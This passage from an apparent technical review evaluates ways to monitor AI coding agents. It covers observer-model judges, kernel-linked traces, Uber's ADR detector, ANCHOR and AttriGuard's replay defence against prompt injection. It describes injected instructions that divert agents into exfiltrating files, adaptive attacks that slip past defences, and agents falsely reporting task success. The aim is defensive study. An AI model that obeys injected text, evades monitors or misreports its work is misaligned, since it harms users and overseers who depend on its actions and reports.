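The papers also don't show whether the confidence scores are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 95% of findings with a score of 0.95 are correct. Checking this requires many findings with known answers, and Bao and colleagues say they still need to measure their observer's accuracy. The score also depends on the links. If AgentLoupe had given a backup job the wrong chain identifier, the observer could assign just as high a score to a finding based on that mistake.

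A fair test would include the same C project with a harmless web page, a build that uploads its results at the user's request, and an ordinary scheduled job. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a suitable test design for model judges in general. It uses agent runs that the researchers constructed with known labels, so any flag on a clean run is a false positive.

It also scores the judge's confidence, partly with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the judge is right, 0 if wrong). At 0.95 confidence, a correct finding has a squared difference of 0.0025 and a wrong one has 0.9025, so a judge that is often confidently wrong gets a poor score.

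### The same events in two tasks

In this constructed pair, an agent runs the same script in two different tasks.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | "Send the account list to our auditor" | "Repair the login test" |
| Tool call | `sh tools/send_report.sh` | `sh tools/send_report.sh` |
| File event | `curl` opens `accounts.csv` | `curl` opens `accounts.csv` |
| Network event | `curl` connects to 203.0.113.20, port 443 | `curl` connects to 203.0.113.20, port 443 |
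| Did the user ask for this? | Yes | No |

A kernel monitor cannot distinguish the two tasks, however accurate its links are. An observer model that also reads the requests probably can.

Now suppose the company does not allow the developer in Task A to share customer data. The request, the tool call and the events are the same as before, but the transfer is no longer authorized. The observer can't learn this from the trace, because it depends on the company's rules.

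Zhang's Agent libOS, the runtime that records its own actions, keeps authorization separate from evidence. It checks the agent's permissions and any limits set for the task. If data will leave the system, it also checks whether that data may go to that recipient. Human approval cannot make up for a missing permission, and a record of past actions never grants one. With such a system, an investigator could look up whether the company had permitted the transfer instead of asking a model to infer it.

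An action can be permitted and still not be what the user wanted. For example, a developer who asks an agent to repair a login test may be allowed to delete accounts but still be upset if the test deletes a real one.

The events in the table also don't prove that the auditor received the list. `curl` could open the file, connect to the server and then stop because the server's security certificate was invalid. The kernel probes named by Zheng and colleagues don't record the data a program sends. A command that includes both the file and the destination makes a transfer likely. Decrypted text from `curl` or a record from the receiving server would be much stronger evidence.

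### Detection results from Uber

Uber's ADR system provides better measurements of how well models judge agent sessions. Li and colleagues use GPT-4o for a quick first check that closes only sessions that look clearly harmless. Claude Sonnet 4 examines the rest and can look up a tool's source code, known attack techniques and company policies.

The ADR paper compares ADR with three earlier detectors on two benchmarks. The paper's own benchmark, ADR-Bench, has 42 malicious and 260 harmless tasks. The other is AgentDojo, a public benchmark for injected instructions, from which the paper uses 38 malicious and 55 harmless tasks.

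| Detector | ADR-Bench: attacks found, of 42 | ADR-Bench: false alarms, of 260 | AgentDojo: attacks found, of 38 | AgentDojo: false alarms, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

These results suggest that a model can separate many attacks from ordinary work if it has the session's context. But ADR missed a third of the attacks on its own benchmark. Although it raised no false alarms in 260 tasks, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.1%. At Uber's volume of 10,000 sessions a day, that would mean up to 115 false alarms daily.

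In actual use, Uber's analysts judged 49% of the alerts to be false positives and 34% to be true positives, most often exposed passwords or keys. The remaining 17% were "true positives non-malicious", mainly from security staff and penetration testers, whose job includes carrying out attacks. In those sessions, ADR identified the activity correctly but did not detect that the person was allowed to do it.

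Li and colleagues point out that many of the false positives were cautious referrals of complicated sessions, so the 49% is not directly comparable with the benchmark results. But the analysts still had to review those sessions. The deployment figures also cover only alerts, so they don't show how many attacks ADR missed.

Other benchmark results suggest that authorization is a weak point. ADR found only 1 of the 5 attacks in which an agent misused or exceeded its permissions. Removing its access to company policies barely changed the share of attacks it found, from 0.667 to 0.675. (The second figure fits 27 of 40 attacks, so a couple of tasks may be missing.) Li and colleagues think most of the attacks broke obvious security rules, which a model could recognise without the policies. If so, the benchmark provides little evidence about cases like the auditor's list, where the answer depends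 on a particular company's rules.

ADR's findings should transfer fairly well to an observer that reads prompts, tool calls and their results, because ADR gets the same kinds of data from session files. The findings don't show how well a model would interpret the kernel events in a linked trace. Those events could reveal what a script did, but they would also make the trace longer. Sessions with a lot of context, such as the analysis of large codebases, already caused many of Uber's false positives.

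### Language models reading kernel records

The closest evidence on kernel events comes from investigations of attacks on ordinary computers. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) used records from DARPA's attack exercises in 2018 and 2019. Those exercises involved no AI agents, and scripts generated the normal activity.

OCR-APT gives a language model suspicious parts of a provenance graph. The model had no information about what was normal on the machine. In published reports from the system, it interpreted the routine monitoring tool `vmstat` as reconnaissance and a package backup job as an attempt to gain higher privileges and keep access to the machine.

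The paper's own system, ANCHOR, adds a *baseline*, a record of which processes, files and connections normally occur together on that machine. ANCHOR also keeps earlier findings that the model rated highly suspicious, so the model can connect events from different times. With the baseline, ANCHOR first marked `vmstat` as suspicious and then correctly dismissed it.

On one dataset, the model recovered 7 of 16 known signs of the attack, such as malicious files and addresses, from the selected events alone. It recovered 14 when it also had the baseline and the earlier findings, but the number it placed in the right stage of the attack rose only from 2 to 6. On two Android datasets, the full system recovered 3 of 14 signs on one and 7 of 18 on the other.

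These scores count what the model found, so a report would not lose points for also flagging harmless programs. One case gives some indication of how often that happens. ANCHOR's detector selected 23 time windows, of which 12 contained labelled attack activity. The model kept 14, so at least 2 contained no labelled attack activity. It discarded the other 9, which would have saved an analyst some work.

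Judging an agent trace probably requires a baseline too. Zheng and colleagues write that AgentSight's observer receives the trace, but they don't mention a record of what the agent or project normally does. Without one, the observer might flag an unusual but harmless build step as an attack.

ANCHOR's scores are much less likely to transfer. Unlike the DARPA records, a linked trace includes the user's request, which could explain an unfamiliar command. But coding agents behave less predictably than scripted activity. If a group of events looks suspicious and includes a file or process with no baseline record, ANCHOR automatically raises the group to "highly suspicious". Coding agents constantly create new files and scripts, so this rule could produce many false alarms.

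### Testing which input caused a call

An observer model can only infer from a trace why an agent made a call. AttriGuard, a defence against injected instructions, runs an experiment instead. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, replay each step with altered tool results and check whether the agent still makes the same call. The method works as follows:

1. The agent's model proposes a tool call.
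2. AttriGuard copies the conversation and keeps the user's request and the agent's earlier actions unchanged. A second model rewrites the tool results to keep their facts but weaken any instructions. For example, it changes "You should send the report" into a statement that the text recommends sending it.
3. The agent's model proposes its next step from this altered copy.
4. If the same call appears, AttriGuard allows the original one to run. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the original call still fits the user's task. If the tool does not appear at all, AttriGuard blocks the call.

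Keeping the earlier actions fixed is important because two runs of an agent often diverge for harmless reasons. AttriGuard rewrites the tool results instead of deleting them because the agent may need a fact from them, such as an address.

In the underlying theory, the *control effect* of the tool results on a call *c* is

CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*),

where *p* is the probability of the call with the original results and *p*₀ is its probability with the instructions weakened. If a model makes the call 90% of the time with the original web page and 3% of the time with the altered one, the effect is log(0.9/0.03), or about 3.4. If the second figure is 88%, the effect is about 0.02, and the page's instructions made almost no difference.

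These probabilities generally aren't available from commercial models, so AttriGuard uses a single replay as a rough substitute. A call with an 80% chance of appearing in each version would be missing from a fifth of the replays by chance. AttriGuard reduces this problem by setting the model to choose its most likely output, but the results still varied somewhat between runs.

AttriGuard stopped all the attacks in the main AgentDojo tests, which used 882 attack instances, four standard kinds of attack and four models. Without a defence, an average of 16.9% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash. AttriGuard raised the average running time with that model from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds. When attackers could adapt their attacks over up to 200 attempts, they succeeded in 4 of 61 cases with Gemini and 6 of 61 with Llama 3.3 70B. In every successful case, the attacker's goal could pass for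 a reasonable part of the user's task.

AttriGuard also produces false positives. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, which can require up to 18 tool calls, Llama completed roughly 20% fewer harmless tasks with AttriGuard than without it. According to He and colleagues, Llama's choices varied more over these long tasks, so AttriGuard sometimes blocked legitimate calls.

Replay gives better evidence about what caused an action than an observer's opinion does, but it can't show whether the action was authorized. If a user asks the agent to complete a to-do list in a file, the file is supposed to control what the agent does, and replay can't show whether someone else added an item. He et al. exclude cases in which the user lets outside text fully determine what the agent does, which removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack instances along with attacks that only produce text.

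This limit matters especially for coding agents, because projects give them instructions in files such as `AGENTS.md`. He and colleagues also expect the method to work less well on code, where facts and instructions can have the same form. AgentDojo covers office work, Slack, travel and banking, so the results may not apply to software development.

AttriGuard works while the agent is running, but an investigator could try something similar afterwards. A full capture of the model traffic contains the request that preceded the suspicious call. In the diverted build, the investigator could weaken the web page's hidden instructions in that request, send it to the same model several times and count how often the call appeared. This would not work if the monitor had saved only part of the request or the provider had withdrawn the model. None of the four prototypes includes such a test.

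### The agent's own explanation

Asking the agent why it made a call is a poor substitute for replay. He et al. warn that a compromised model can later give a justification that makes a malicious action look reasonable.

Explanations can also be unreliable when nobody has attacked the agent. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that report success although the state of their environment shows that they failed. On one benchmark, the reasoning model Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false success, 79%. In its reasoning text, the model often argued, without checking, that the task was complete.

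Kernel events can expose some false explanations, such as when the agent writes that the login test passed but process 4121, which ran the test, exited with status 1. They can't confirm the agent's claim that an upload was a backup, because the same upload made for another purpose would leave the same trace.

### How reliable the observer is

The observer reads the agent's explanations, commands and file names, and often the outside text that influenced the agent, so it is not independent of the agent even if it is a different model. Li and colleagues list attempts to influence their detector as a risk, and rerun their benchmarks before they change its models or prompts. ANCHOR's tests don't cover this risk, because Zheng, He and colleagues assume nobody manipulates the model.

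One precaution is to give the judge less text. AttriGuard's judge receives only the user's task, the proposed call and the alternatives from the replay. The AttriGuard paper (He et al.) suggests that this restricted context helped the system withstand adaptive attacks. An observer that has to explain a whole session needs more context, but investigators can at least store its verdict separately from the events, so that a wrong verdict doesn't change the record.

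Model judges also make mistakes when no one is trying to mislead them. An audit in *OmniStepBench* (2026) found 143 cases in which a judge gave an agent credit that the evidence of execution did not support, often because the judge mistook plausible text for completed work. A second model carried out the audit and checked only scores that met certain rules, so the count does not give an error rate.

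*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that simple text classifiers found 4 to 8 times as many false successes as the best model judge for the same amount of human review. For high-stakes uses, it recommends comparing an agent's actions directly with the state of its environment. A linked trace could support such checks. If the agent reports that it ran pytest, a program can check the trace for the pytest process and its exit status without an observer model.

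An observer would also need to be measured more than once. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the agent runs it reads, so a rate measured on one agent may not hold for another. It recommends auditing a random sample. For an observer model, that sample should include sessions it rated harmless, because reviewing only the alerts, as Uber's analysts did, cannot show what the observer missed.
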